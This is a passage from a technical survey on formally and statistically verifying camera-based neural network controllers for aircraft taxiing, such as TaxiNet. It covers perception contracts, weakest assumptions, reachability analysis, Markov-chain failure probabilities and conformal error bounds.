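One image per offset and heading is not enough for taxiing, because the camera may see either a dash or a gap. Akinwande and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that a deterministic model leaves out the variation that makes verification difficult. One remedy would be to add distance along the runway to the state, as Chakraborty and Bansal did for their map of failures. But with 128 values for distance, the taxiing grid would grow from 16,384 cells to about 2.1 million.

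### Drawing the runway from geometry

A runway line has a simple, known shape, so a camera model can compute its image from the laws of perspective, without any training. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) builds such a model for a landing aircraft.

Their model is a pinhole camera, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point onto the sensor. Perspective involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. They avoid this division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway edge line appear in the image. For each pixel, the model then checks whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides. A ReLU network can do this check exactly, with weights that come directly from the geometry.

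Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. For an image of 16 by 16 pixels, that is 17,408 ReLUs per line, while TinyTaxiNet has 32 in total. They combined the model with a small landing controller and proved that the aircraft avoids a specified unsafe region. Checking the network took an average of 76 seconds per region of the state space.

The images have only black and white pixels, show only the two runway edges and contain no noise. This camera model could not produce the shadows or the painted marking that made TaxiNet err in other studies.

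*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) covers scenes with several moving parts. Its method divides an image into objects, calculates how each one moves or rotates as the state changes, and bounds the brightness of every pixel in the recombined image. If the description of the scene is correct, the bounds contain every image it allows, a guarantee that a learned generator does not provide.

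Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard exercises with carts, poles and jointed arms, but not on taxiing. The runway's shape in the camera image changes with perspective as the aircraft moves, so taxiing would require more complicated transformations than a rotating arm does.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use geometry to train a new network instead of checking an existing one. Their network estimates the camera's position and angle relative to a flat object of known shape, with a proven limit on its error, but the proof does not cover an aircraft's path. They give taxiway markings as examples of suitable objects, and they tested the method with real images of a traffic sign.

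The bound holds under three conditions: the object is completely in view, camera positions that produce the same image are close together, and the real image differs from the ideal one by only a limited number of pixels. A runway centerline would break the first condition because it extends beyond the image, and the second because its identical dashes make the view repeat along the runway. The repetition matters less for TaxiNet, which only has to estimate the sideways distance and the heading, so a modified version of the method might still work.

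### From the model to a real camera

None of these methods proves that its images match those of a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. They trained it only on simulated images and plan to try real ones. Geng and colleagues also limit their guarantees to the modelled system and suggest a statistical bound on how far its path can deviate from the real system's.

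The geometric models make the assumptions easier to see, but someone still has to check them. An engineer can measure a lens or the width of a painted line, but would find it much harder to show that no shadow, puddle or tire mark will ever change more pixels than the bound allows.

A formal link would have to state that, for every aircraft position and operating condition, the camera's image is close enough to one the model can produce. Only samples of the camera's images are available, and they cannot prove that the model is missing nothing. At most, they support a statistical bound on the images or directly on the errors in the network's estimates.

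## How accurate must the network be for the aircraft to stay safe?

A bound on the network's errors is useful only if someone knows how large an error the aircraft can tolerate. That limit depends on the safety requirement, the steering law and the aircraft's motion, and a few equations describe all three. Several research groups therefore first calculate which estimates would keep the aircraft safe, then check whether the network provides them.

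### Two conditions

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls the result of the first step a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that gives a set M(x) of allowed estimates for each true state x. The contract comes with a set R of safe states and has to meet two conditions:

Correctness: f(x, g(z)) is in R, for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x)

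Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every state x in R and every operating condition e

Here g is the controller, f is the vehicle's motion over one step, h is the camera and network together, and e is the light, weather and anything else that affects the image. If both conditions hold and the vehicle starts in R, it stays in R. The first estimate is in the allowed set, so the next state is in R, where the next estimate is again in the allowed set, and so on.

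The correctness condition doesn't involve images, so standard tools can prove it. It doesn't involve the network either, so if Boeing retrains the network, the proof still holds and only the conformance check has to be repeated.

Conformance involves the camera, but it is easier to test than Katz and colleagues' image generator because only two numbers per image matter, rather than every pixel. An engineer can check these numbers using photographs from a real aircraft whose position is known from more accurate sensors.

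### A contract for the taxiing aircraft

The steering law of Katz and colleagues makes a small example possible. Suppose the network overestimates the offset by e_p metres and the heading by e_θ degrees. The steering angle is then wrong by

w = 0.74 e_p + 0.44 e_θ degrees

Let the aircraft start on the centerline, pointing straight ahead, with Boeing's limit of 1.5 m as the requirement. A constant steering error w eventually puts it w/0.74 m off the line. Errors that vary over time could in principle do more harm by making the aircraft swing from side to side. But this steering law damps such swings so strongly that, at small angles, the worst sequence of errors takes the aircraft less than 1% further than a constant error does. The tolerable steering error is therefore about 1.5 × 0.74 = 1.1 degrees, which gives the contract:

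M(p, θ) = all estimates p̂, θ̂ for which 0.74 (p̂ − p) + 0.44 (θ̂ − θ) lies between −1.1 and 1.1

R is the set of all states that the aircraft can reach from the centerline with errors of this size.

An error of about 1.5 m in the offset alone, or 2.5 degrees in the heading alone, is just within the contract. Errors of 1 m and 1 degree in the same direction together change the steering by 1.18 degrees, which breaks the contract. But an estimate that is 2 m too far right and 3 degrees too far left meets it, because the two errors nearly cancel.

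For the looser requirement of staying within 10 m, the limit on w rises to about 7.4 degrees. Boeing's 24-layer network misjudged the offset by 1.185 m and the heading by 7.86 degrees on average. With this steering law, the heading error alone would contribute 3.5 degrees to w, which is three times the tight limit and about half the loose one. That network has its own controller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the heading estimate needs more attention than the offset estimate.

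The contract is stricter than necessary because it limits the error in each estimate separately. It forbids even a single large error that later estimates would correct.

The error a contract allows can also vary with the aircraft's state, and how it varies depends on the requirement. Suppose a designer requires that an aircraft parallel to the line never turn away from it. If the network's heading estimate is exact, it can then underestimate an offset of 5 m by up to 5 m and an offset of 0.5 m by up to 0.5 m, but it must make no error when the aircraft is on the line. A requirement to stay on the pavement instead allows the most error in the middle.

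### Building a contract from data

The contract above treats all errors alike, but a real network may be biased in one part of the runway and erratic in another. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, take this into account. They divide the vehicle's states into cells and build a separate allowed set for each:

1. Run the network on images with known positions. For a road vehicle, the team collected at least 300 images per cell.
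2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. The prediction becomes the centre of the allowed set, so a constant bias in the network shifts the centre.
3. Use an optimisation program to find the estimate nearest the centre that would break the requirement for some state in the cell. The allowed set is a disc around the centre that stops just short of this distance.
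4. Put the allowed sets into the vehicle's control program in place of the camera and network. Then use CBMC, a tool that checks C code, to prove that the requirement holds.
5. Run the network on new images and count how many estimates fall inside the discs. The team calls this share the precision.

Each disc is centred using the data, but its size depends only on the safety requirement. If the network's estimates scatter too widely, some fall outside the disc and the precision drops.

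The team tested two ground vehicles rather than an aircraft. The first was a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric road vehicle that uses a network called LaneNet to find lane markings. The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The second was a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco and hits the plants if it strays more than 0.228 m.

The requirement for the road vehicle was that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase from one step to the next. In the finest division, with 160 cells, the precision exceeded 90% in several cells but was very low in a band that included the safest state, with the vehicle in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. As in the taxiing example, this is because only a perfect estimate keeps the tracking error from growing when it is already zero. When Hsieh and colleagues required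 only that the offset not grow, the band moved to the cells along the middle of the lane. The low values there come from the strict requirement, so they are not a sign of a bad network.

A disc is also a poor fit for some allowed sets. In the taxiing contract, the allowed estimates form a long strip, because errors in offset and heading can cancel. A disc that fits inside the strip excludes some harmless estimates, such as the one that is 2 m and 3 degrees off.

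But high precision doesn't prove safety either. The 2021 paper warns against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may not occur in the same proportions in real driving. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, the journal version by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, is less careful and concludes that the system is safe wherever precision is over 90%, although up to one estimate in ten may then lie outside the set that the proof covers.

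Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replace the discs with logical formulas, which can describe sets of many shapes. A decision tree produces a formula that includes every estimate the network gave on the training images. A checking program then looks for an estimate that the formula allows but that would break the requirement. If it finds one, the tree produces a new formula that excludes it, and the cycle repeats until the checker finds none.

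They tested the method on the same two types of vehicle and report high precision on images from later runs. They also recommend using contracts during test drives in which extra sensors measure the true position. On a dry road, a bad estimate may have no visible consequences, but checking it against the contract shows that it would have been dangerous at another speed or on a wet road.

The group's later studies moved to aircraft, but none of its contract studies described here tests a taxiing one. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers automatic landing, and *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts to find the range of lighting in which a landing system remains stable. Boeing has helped to fund this work, and the science magazine Nautilus reports that the company planned to try the group's method on an experimental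 aircraft.

### The least that TaxiNet must deliver

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing calculate the weakest assumption about the network, which is the least demanding condition that guarantees safety. This is the closest thing to a contract for TaxiNet, because the modelled aircraft stays safe if and only if the network meets the condition. The condition applies to the whole sequence of estimates, so it can allow a wrong estimate that later ones correct.

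The aircraft has to stay within 8 m of the centerline and 35 degrees of its direction. The team models the aircraft and controller with a small number of discrete states. In the simplest version, the taxiway has a middle section that extends 2.7 m to either side of the centerline, and one section on each side of that. The heading is classed as left, straight or right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centerline's direction. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. A turn changes the heading by one class, and an aircraft that ends a step pointing left or right also moves one section that way.

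With perfect estimates, the modelled aircraft never breaks its limits. The team then lets the network return any of the nine possible estimates at every step, however wrong, and computes the assumption as follows:

1. Explore every state the aircraft can reach, and mark those that break a limit.
2. Work backward, and also mark every state from which the aircraft reaches a marked one before the network can return another estimate.
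3. Forbid each estimate that would lead to a marked state. The remaining sequences of estimates form the assumption.

If the aircraft starts in the middle section with a straight heading, it can reach seven safe states. The network's estimate affects the aircraft only through the command it produces, and three of the nine possible estimates produce each command.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Allowed estimates |
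|---|---|---|
| Middle section, straight | all | 9 of 9 |
| Middle section, pointing to one side | all except turning further to that side | 6 of 9 |
| Side section, straight | all except turning outwards | 6 of 9 |
| Side section, pointing outwards | only turning back | 3 of 9 |

These rules amount to a perception contract, because they list the allowed estimates for each true state. For example, if the aircraft is 5 m to the right and points 20 degrees to the right, the network may place it on the centerline as long as it recognises that the aircraft points right, because the controller turns left either way. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses these rules to help define requirements for the network. They also suggest training the network to satisfy the rules, which is easier than estimating the exact position.

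The calculation remains manageable when the taxiway has more sections:

| Sections across the taxiway | States of aircraft and controller | States of the assumption | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The team also computes a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates, since the true position is not available during operation. This version can be used as a run-time monitor that stops the aircraft at the first forbidden estimate. For example, if the first estimate makes the controller turn right, the modelled aircraft is then in the right section and pointing right, so the monitor accepts only an estimate that makes the controller turn it back.

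The monitor works because the model involves no chance, so the known starting point and the commands so far determine exactly where the modelled aircraft is. The monitor's seven states match the seven safe states in the first table, and the 301 states of the largest version fit the same pattern. In effect, the monitor uses dead reckoning, adding up past movements from a known start. Wind, tire slip or an inexact start would make a real aircraft's position differ from the calculated one, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

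Because the model's states are coarse, a network could also follow every rule while the real aircraft left the taxiway. An aircraft that is 7.9 m right of the centerline and points 34 degrees to the right moves sideways at 2.8 m/s when it taxis at 5 m/s. It passes the 8 m limit within a twentieth of a second, whatever the network returns, but in the model a single left turn keeps it on the taxiway.

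Adding more sections would not fix this, because the heading still has only three classes. With 101 sections, each is 0.16 m wide, and an aircraft at an angle of 23 degrees crosses one in about 0.08 seconds. If one step still corresponds to one section, the aircraft would have to change its heading by a whole class in that time, which it can't do. A dependable version would have to include every movement that the equations of motion permit, as Katz and colleagues' grid does.

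Păsăreanu and colleagues verified that the model, when combined with the monitor, never breaks the two limits. They also used a probabilistic model of the network's errors to estimate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. The probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises more slowly for a more accurate network.

### Worst-case errors in continuous motion

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses the continuous equations of motion instead of the coarse states. Its method, RoVer-CoRe, assumes that the error in each estimate stays within fixed limits. It then finds all the starting states from which some sequence of such errors would push the aircraft off the runway.

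As in the failure maps of Chakraborty and Bansal, V(x, t) is the smallest distance to the runway edge, here from time t to the end of the run. But instead of using one network's estimates, it assumes the most harmful errors within the limits, so the result holds for every network that respects them. V satisfies

min { ∂V/∂t + H, (10 − |p|) − V } = 0

H = the minimum, over all permitted errors e, of ∇V · h(x, e)

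where h(x, e) is the aircraft's motion when the estimates contain the error e. The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which the safety margin grows fastest, so ∇V · h is the rate at which the margin changes as the aircraft moves. H takes the error that makes this rate as low as possible. The other term in the first equation keeps V from exceeding the present distance to the edge. A program starts at the end of the run, where V = 10 − |p|, and works backward in time. The aircraft can be forced off the runway from any state where V is zero or negative.

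Finding the most harmful error at every state is hard for a complicated controller. It is easy for the taxiing controller because a larger error in one direction always changes the steering further in that direction, so the worst error is always at one of the error limits. Lin and colleagues computed V for about a million states and a 20-second run in at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The values between grid points are approximate, as in the failure maps.

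The team took the error limits from a network's estimates on a test set of X-Plane images. A coverage of 0.99 means that the limits contain 99% of the observed errors. An aircraft that starts on the centerline and points straight ahead is safe with limits up to a coverage of 0.9968. The team used the steering law of Katz and colleagues, expressed in radians, so the worked example applies. At this threshold, the two limits should combine to a steering error of about 7.4 degrees. Errors of 5 m in position and 8.4 degrees in heading, both in the same direction, would produce this steering error.

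A coverage of 0.9968 means that about one image in 310 has an error beyond the limits, not that the aircraft is safe with a probability of 99.68%. At one image per second and with independent errors, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such image, and the guarantee would not apply to them. Most of these runs would probably still end safely, because RoVer-CoRe assumes the worst permitted error at every moment, and real errors would rarely follow that pattern for long. They might do so if a painted marking misled the network in image after image.

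Lin and colleagues also use the method to choose the controller's gains, the factors by which it multiplies the estimated offset and heading. At a coverage of 0.997, the original gains are no longer safe, but other combinations are. The effect of a constant error helps to explain why. Writing k_p and k_θ for the sizes of the two gains, such an error shifts the aircraft by

e_p + (k_θ / k_p) e_θ

A large heading gain therefore magnifies the effect of a heading error. In one simulated run, the aircraft drifted off the runway while the estimates indicated that it was aligned with the centerline. Raising the offset gain reduces this effect, but too high a gain makes the aircraft overcorrect and leave the runway. No choice of gains removes the first term, so no controller of this type can compensate for a constant offset error of 10 m.

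The demonstrated improvement in coverage is small, from 0.9968 to 0.997. But changing two numbers in the controller is much easier than retraining a network, and the effect can be calculated in advance for all errors within the limits.

In another test, a simulated lunar rover had to avoid obstacles. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations from each starting state with random errors, but these missed many of the unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. Julian and colleagues had seen the same difference between random and worst-case disturbances in their stress tests of TinyTaxiNet. In a simplified version of the rover task, a standard program that over-approximates reachable sets marked an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's.

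### Conformance on samples

The main objection to all these methods is that researchers can test conformance on samples but cannot prove it, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge.

If all 300 test images in a cell produce estimates inside the allowed set, we can be 95% confident only that no more than 1% of all images in that cell would produce estimates outside it. At one image per second, a 1% rate would mean one bad estimate every 100 seconds on average. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million images, all with estimates inside the set.

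One response is to quantify the remaining uncertainty. The journal version of the study by Hsieh and colleagues gives a statistical lower bound on the precision. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) reverses the mapping with a contract that takes an estimate and returns a region that contains the true value with high probability, which is what a controller needs during operation. Using this contract, a small quadcopter landed safely on a pad, which it had failed to do without it.

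On test data, the true value was outside the region less than 0.2% of the time. The theoretical guarantee is probably much weaker, because it includes a term proportional to √(n/N), where n is the number of parameters in the network that represents the contract and N is the number of samples. With 10,000 parameters and a million samples, the square root is 0.1, or 10%, before the formula multiplies it by constants.

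*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies a simpler statistical method, conformal prediction, to a taxiing network. The method uses labelled images to work out how many answers the network must return for the true one to be among them at a chosen rate. All such guarantees assume that future images come from the same mix of conditions as the samples, so they don't cover afternoon shadows if the samples had none.

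*GUARDIAN* uses a solver instead of sampling to bound how far small changes to the pixels can move the network's estimate. The bound does not show that the original estimate was accurate.

Simulations of a road vehicle suggest that gaps in conformance matter in practice. Miao and colleagues simulated a cruise control system that uses a camera to keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, in weather that included rain and fog. They learned an inverse contract from data and made the controller act on the riskiest state that the contract allowed for each estimate. This prevented violations in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement. They attribute the other 12 to states that the learned contract had wrongly left out.

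Proofs that use an image generator also depend on samples, but a violation of a contract is easier to recognise. Each labelled image is a separate test, and an estimate can violate the contract long before an aircraft leaves the pavement. The painted marking at Grant County airport rarely caused a failure in random simulations. Checking the network's estimate against a contract could have revealed the error with a single photograph of the marking from the right position, but someone would have had to take it.

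## How likely is the aircraft to leave the taxiway?

A perception contract states which errors the aircraft can tolerate, but a real network will sometimes make larger ones. An engineer who measures how often each error occurs can use a model of the closed loop to calculate how often these errors would make the aircraft leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for Boeing's 24-layer network in their 2023 closed-loop study, a joint project of NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon, the University of York and Boeing.

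### Replacing the camera with a table

The study divides the taxiway into five sections (center, left, far left, right and far right) and the heading into three classes. The team ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it read each true class as each other class. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. For the heading, it looks like this:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Total |
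|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

The network read 4,748 of the 7,035 straight headings correctly, so the model uses 0.675 as the probability that the network reads a straight heading correctly. The other entries in the table become probabilities in the same way, and a second table covers the offset.

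Together, the two tables replace the camera, the weather and the network in the analysis. Their size depends only on the number of classes, so a network with millions of parameters is no harder to analyse than TinyTaxiNet. The closed-loop proofs that use an image generator become harder as the network grows.

The tables also show where the network is weak. It recognises 96% of left-pointing headings but only 52% of right-pointing ones. The team thinks the camera's position may explain the difference. The network places 84% of centered aircraft in the correct section, but only 36% of those on the far right and 25% of those on the far left.

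The network read 211 right-pointing aircraft as pointing left, which is more than one in ten, although Păsăreanu and colleagues write that it makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing left with right. Their claim is almost true for the offset, with eight such cases in the table. The first row has no such error in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

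### From misreadings to failures

The controller and the aircraft follow the same coarse rules as in the team's study of the weakest assumption. A turn changes the heading by one class, and an aircraft that is pointing left or right at the end of a step moves one section in that direction.

When the aircraft is on the centerline and points straight ahead, the controller should go straight. It turns right instead if the network reads the position as center and the heading as left. The model treats the two readings as independent, so this has a probability of 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. The controller also turns right if the network reads the position as left and the heading as anything but right, which adds 0.010. The total probability of a mistaken right turn is therefore 26.6%.

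The aircraft is now in the right section and points right. There is a 19.9% chance that further misreadings make the controller go straight, which takes the aircraft to the far right. There, the controller has a 17.2% chance of going straight again, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The aircraft is more than 100 times less likely to leave on the left within three moves. Chakraborty and Bansal, who used a different network, also found more failures on the right.

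This system is a Markov chain because its next state depends only on the present one and on fixed probabilities. PRISM, a program for analysing such systems, adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a failure. The team reports that this takes less than 0.1 seconds for the longest runs it checked.

The two requirements are Boeing's limits of 8 m and 35 degrees. In the model, an aircraft breaks the heading limit if it already points to one side and turns further that way. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities as curves. A recalculation from their published tables and code gives these approximate values for an aircraft that starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead:

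| | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 moves, without the guard | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| After 3 moves, with the guard | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| After 29 moves, without the guard | 21% | 25% |
| After 29 moves, with the guard | 14% | 13% |

The guard is a run-time check that rejects doubtful images. After the first few moves, about 2.3% of the remaining runs fail at each move without the guard, and about 1.2% fail with it.

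These numbers probably exaggerate the danger. In the model, one misreading can turn the aircraft by a whole heading class, or about 23 degrees. With the steering law of Katz and colleagues, a single estimate that is wrong by 9 m moves the aircraft only about 1 m off the line. The model's moves also have no fixed duration, so 29 moves do not correspond to a known distance. The results are more useful for comparing two versions of the system than for predicting accidents.

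### What the guard adds

The guard uses rules about the network's neurons to identify images for which the estimate is likely to be wrong by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. The team used Prophecy to mine these rules from a separate set of 5,554 images and kept the ones that matched many images. One rule combines eight conditions on neurons and matches 755 images.

If an image matches one of the rules, the system discards it and takes another. After rejecting M images in a row, it aborts or switches to a safe mode. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard.

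Among the images that pass, the average position error falls from 1.185 to 1.07 m and the average heading error from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees. These averages imply that the heading error on the rejected images averaged about 15 degrees. The guard therefore rejects images with much larger errors than average, but it still passes most of the images whose heading class the network got wrong (2,190 of 3,333).

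If the guard rejects each image independently with probability 0.179, the chance of M rejections in a row is 0.179 to the power M. That is 3.2% for two readings, 0.018% for five, and about one in 30 million for ten, the number in the team's model. Repeated readings therefore seem to make aborts extremely rare.

But two images of the same place in the same light are likely to have the same problem. Suppose the guard still rejects 17.9% of images overall, but after one rejection it rejects the next image with probability r. The chance that ten readings in a row fail is then 0.179 × r⁹:

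| Chance of a further rejection (r) | Chance of ten rejections in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.179 (independent images) | about 1 in 30 million |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 16% |

In the model, repeated readings also take no time. At one image per second, as in the Stanford experiments, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would travel 50 m without a new estimate during ten readings.

An unnecessary abort is mainly an inconvenience. A lasting error that passes the guard is more dangerous, because the aircraft keeps steering by it.

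### How precise the probabilities are

The entries in the tables are estimated from a limited number of images, so the team used FACT, a program that treats each probability as an unknown and derives a formula for the risk of failure. FACT then finds the lowest and highest risk that fit the image counts at a chosen confidence level.

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed such intervals at confidence levels from 95% to 99% and found narrower ones with the guard than without it. But within two hours FACT could handle only the model's shortest runs, which have three moves. The team also left out misreadings that never occurred in the data. In a smaller test, including them hardly changed the interval but raised the computing time from about 6 to 141 seconds. For the probability of an abort, some intervals did not widen as the confidence level rose. The team suspects that FACT's optimiser could not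 handle such small numbers.

More images would narrow these intervals, especially near the edges of the taxiway. The far-left section has only 398 images, so its 25% probability of a correct reading is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. The margin for straight headings is about 1 point.

These margins cover the luck of the draw, but not a change in conditions. The team assumes that the images in operation come from the same fixed mix as the test images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check this in a new place:

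1. Replace each probability in the model by an interval that fits the original data.
2. Use a model checker to find the highest risk of failure that any values in the intervals allow.
3. Collect data in the new place and calculate how probable it is that the probabilities there lie within the intervals.

The result gives two probabilities. For example, an engineer might be 95% sure that the model applies at a new airport and, if it does, know that at least 99% of runs will be safe. Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated hill-climbing car and an artificial example, but not on taxiing. Scarbro and Mangal use intervals for the same reason in their simplified taxiing system.

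### Errors that last

In all these models, the network's estimate depends only on the aircraft's current state and a new random draw, so an error in the heading estimate at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. This assumption is often false on a runway, where the cause of an error can persist from one step to the next. For example, Fremont and colleagues identified the aircraft's shadow as a cause of failure, and the shadow would be in view for most or all of a 30-second afternoon run.

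The three-step path off the taxiway has a probability of 0.9% if the draws are independent. If whatever caused the first mistake always caused the other two, the probability would be 26.6%, the chance of the first mistake alone. Real cases will lie in between, but we can't tell where from the confusion matrix, because it doesn't record which errors occurred in succession.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how one lasting condition, lighting, affects the network's accuracy. They split Boeing's images into a bright and a dark set and built a confusion matrix for each. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

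In the dark, the network also tends to err in one direction. When the aircraft was on the centerline and pointed straight ahead, the network estimated its heading correctly in 499 dark images, but estimated that it was pointing left in 621. A controller that uses these estimates keeps turning the aircraft right.

The team then calculated the risk of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each. They assumed the aircraft starts centered and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and otherwise starts in the least favorable states.

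| Light in the two stretches | Highest risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the 2023 method, which pools all the images. Its result, 31%, is a reasonable average. The heading accuracies suggest that about 57% of the images are dark, so if the light stayed the same throughout each run, the average risk would be about 33%. But hardly any real run has a risk near 31%. An operator who taxis only in good light would see 31% and reject a system that fails in only 3% of their runs. An operator who taxis at night would underestimate the risk by almost half.

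The absolute numbers depend heavily on details of the model. Both studies use Boeing's images, but over a similar number of steps, the 2023 tables give a combined risk of well over half, compared with 30.7% here. One possible reason is that Watson and colleagues count offset and heading errors as pairs rather than separately. They advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified.

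An operator may not know in advance when the light will change. For this case the team derives a rule that covers any order of bright and dark stretches. Suppose that one stretch of either sort has a risk of at most ε, and that an aircraft that survives it is again in a state from which the same limit holds. Then the risk over k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For a mixture of bright and dark stretches, the team could show this with ε = 0.306, which limits the probability of leaving the taxiway to 52% after two stretches and 84% after five. For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01 if the aircraft starts in a favourable enough state, and the limit is then 9.6% after ten stretches (200 steps).

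Splitting the data helps only with conditions that someone has thought of and can label. Within a bright stretch, the model still draws each image independently, so a shadow or a painted marking can appear at one step and disappear at the next.

Worst-case methods don't have this problem. In the proof by Katz and colleagues, the latent variables may take any permitted value at each step, including the same value every time, so the proof covers a lasting error if the generator can produce the image that causes it. Similarly, when Păsăreanu and colleagues computed the weakest assumption, they let the network return any estimate at any step.

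A worst-case analysis, however, ignores how rare an error is. If it allowed every misreading in the 2023 tables, it would show only that the aircraft can leave the taxiway, because each misreading on the three-step path occurred at least once in the data. A probability is more informative here, but only if the model correctly describes how errors follow each other.

### Sampling whole runs

A tester can avoid modelling how the images within a run depend on each other by simulating complete runs and counting failures. Only the runs have to be independent of each other. A shadow that lasts 30 seconds makes the run it appears in more likely to fail.

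*SAVER* did this for TinyTaxiNet with its 381 noisy runs, which took two hours. The margin is 10 percentage points, so its conclusion that fewer than 90% of runs end within 1 m of the line is reliable only if fewer than 80% of the simulated runs ended that close.

The formula that gives 381 comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error for all possible limits at once, so we can use the same runs to find which limit the aircraft does meet. *SAVER* finds that the limit would have to grow by 0.9 m, to 1.9 m. But 90% of the simulated runs ended within that distance, so after subtracting the margin, the guarantee is only that at least 80% of all runs will.

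A second method, scenario optimisation, needs 126 runs and uses the largest offset among them, 2.25 m, as the new limit. If more than 10% of all runs ended beyond this limit, the chance of seeing none of them in 126 runs would be below 0.9¹²⁶, or about two in a million. So although this limit is looser than the first method's, it has a stronger guarantee, that at least 90% of runs meet it.

Neither result provides much information about lasting errors, because random pixel noise has no lasting cause, such as a shadow. The sampling method would include such errors if the simulator produced them.

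Reducing the margin from 10 percentage points to 0.1 requires about 3.8 million runs, which would take more than two years at *SAVER*'s pace.

### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction, another sampling method, bounds the network's errors instead of counting failures. Suppose a tester measures the largest heading error in each of 99 runs. If a new run is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 measured values.

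In general, a bound that holds with a probability of at least 1 − α is the value at this rank, counting from the smallest of N values:

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them would have been equally likely. Successive images from one run resemble each other, so they are not exchangeable with images from other runs.

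One solution is to compute a separate bound for each time step, using one image from every run. For all the bounds in a 100-step run to hold together with 95% probability, each must hold with 99.95% probability, which requires at least 1,999 runs and makes the bounds very wide.

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead compute a separate bound for each region of the vehicle's states. For each run, they take the largest error while the vehicle was in that region. With five regions, each bound must hold with 99% probability, and 99 runs can be enough for that. Errors are often larger in some states than in others, and separate bounds keep a region with large errors from widening the bound everywhere.

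They then calculate the reachable set, assuming the most harmful errors within these bounds at every step. The vehicle stays inside this set for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%. A lasting error does not weaken the guarantee, because the bound uses the worst error of each run and the reachable set allows for that error continuing.

Using more regions fits the errors better but requires a higher probability for each region. An optimisation program picks the regions, giving more weight to states that the aircraft visits often. One version also gives more weight to early states, since early errors have more time to grow. All the runs must use the controller under study. If an engineer changes the steering law, the aircraft may visit other states, and the tester has to collect new runs.

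Waite and colleagues tested the method on the hill-climbing car, where it gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions and lets the required probability differ between them. It also applies the method to a small racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. Neither study covers taxiing, but the method should suit it because the behaviour of Boeing's network varies so much from one section of the taxiway to another.

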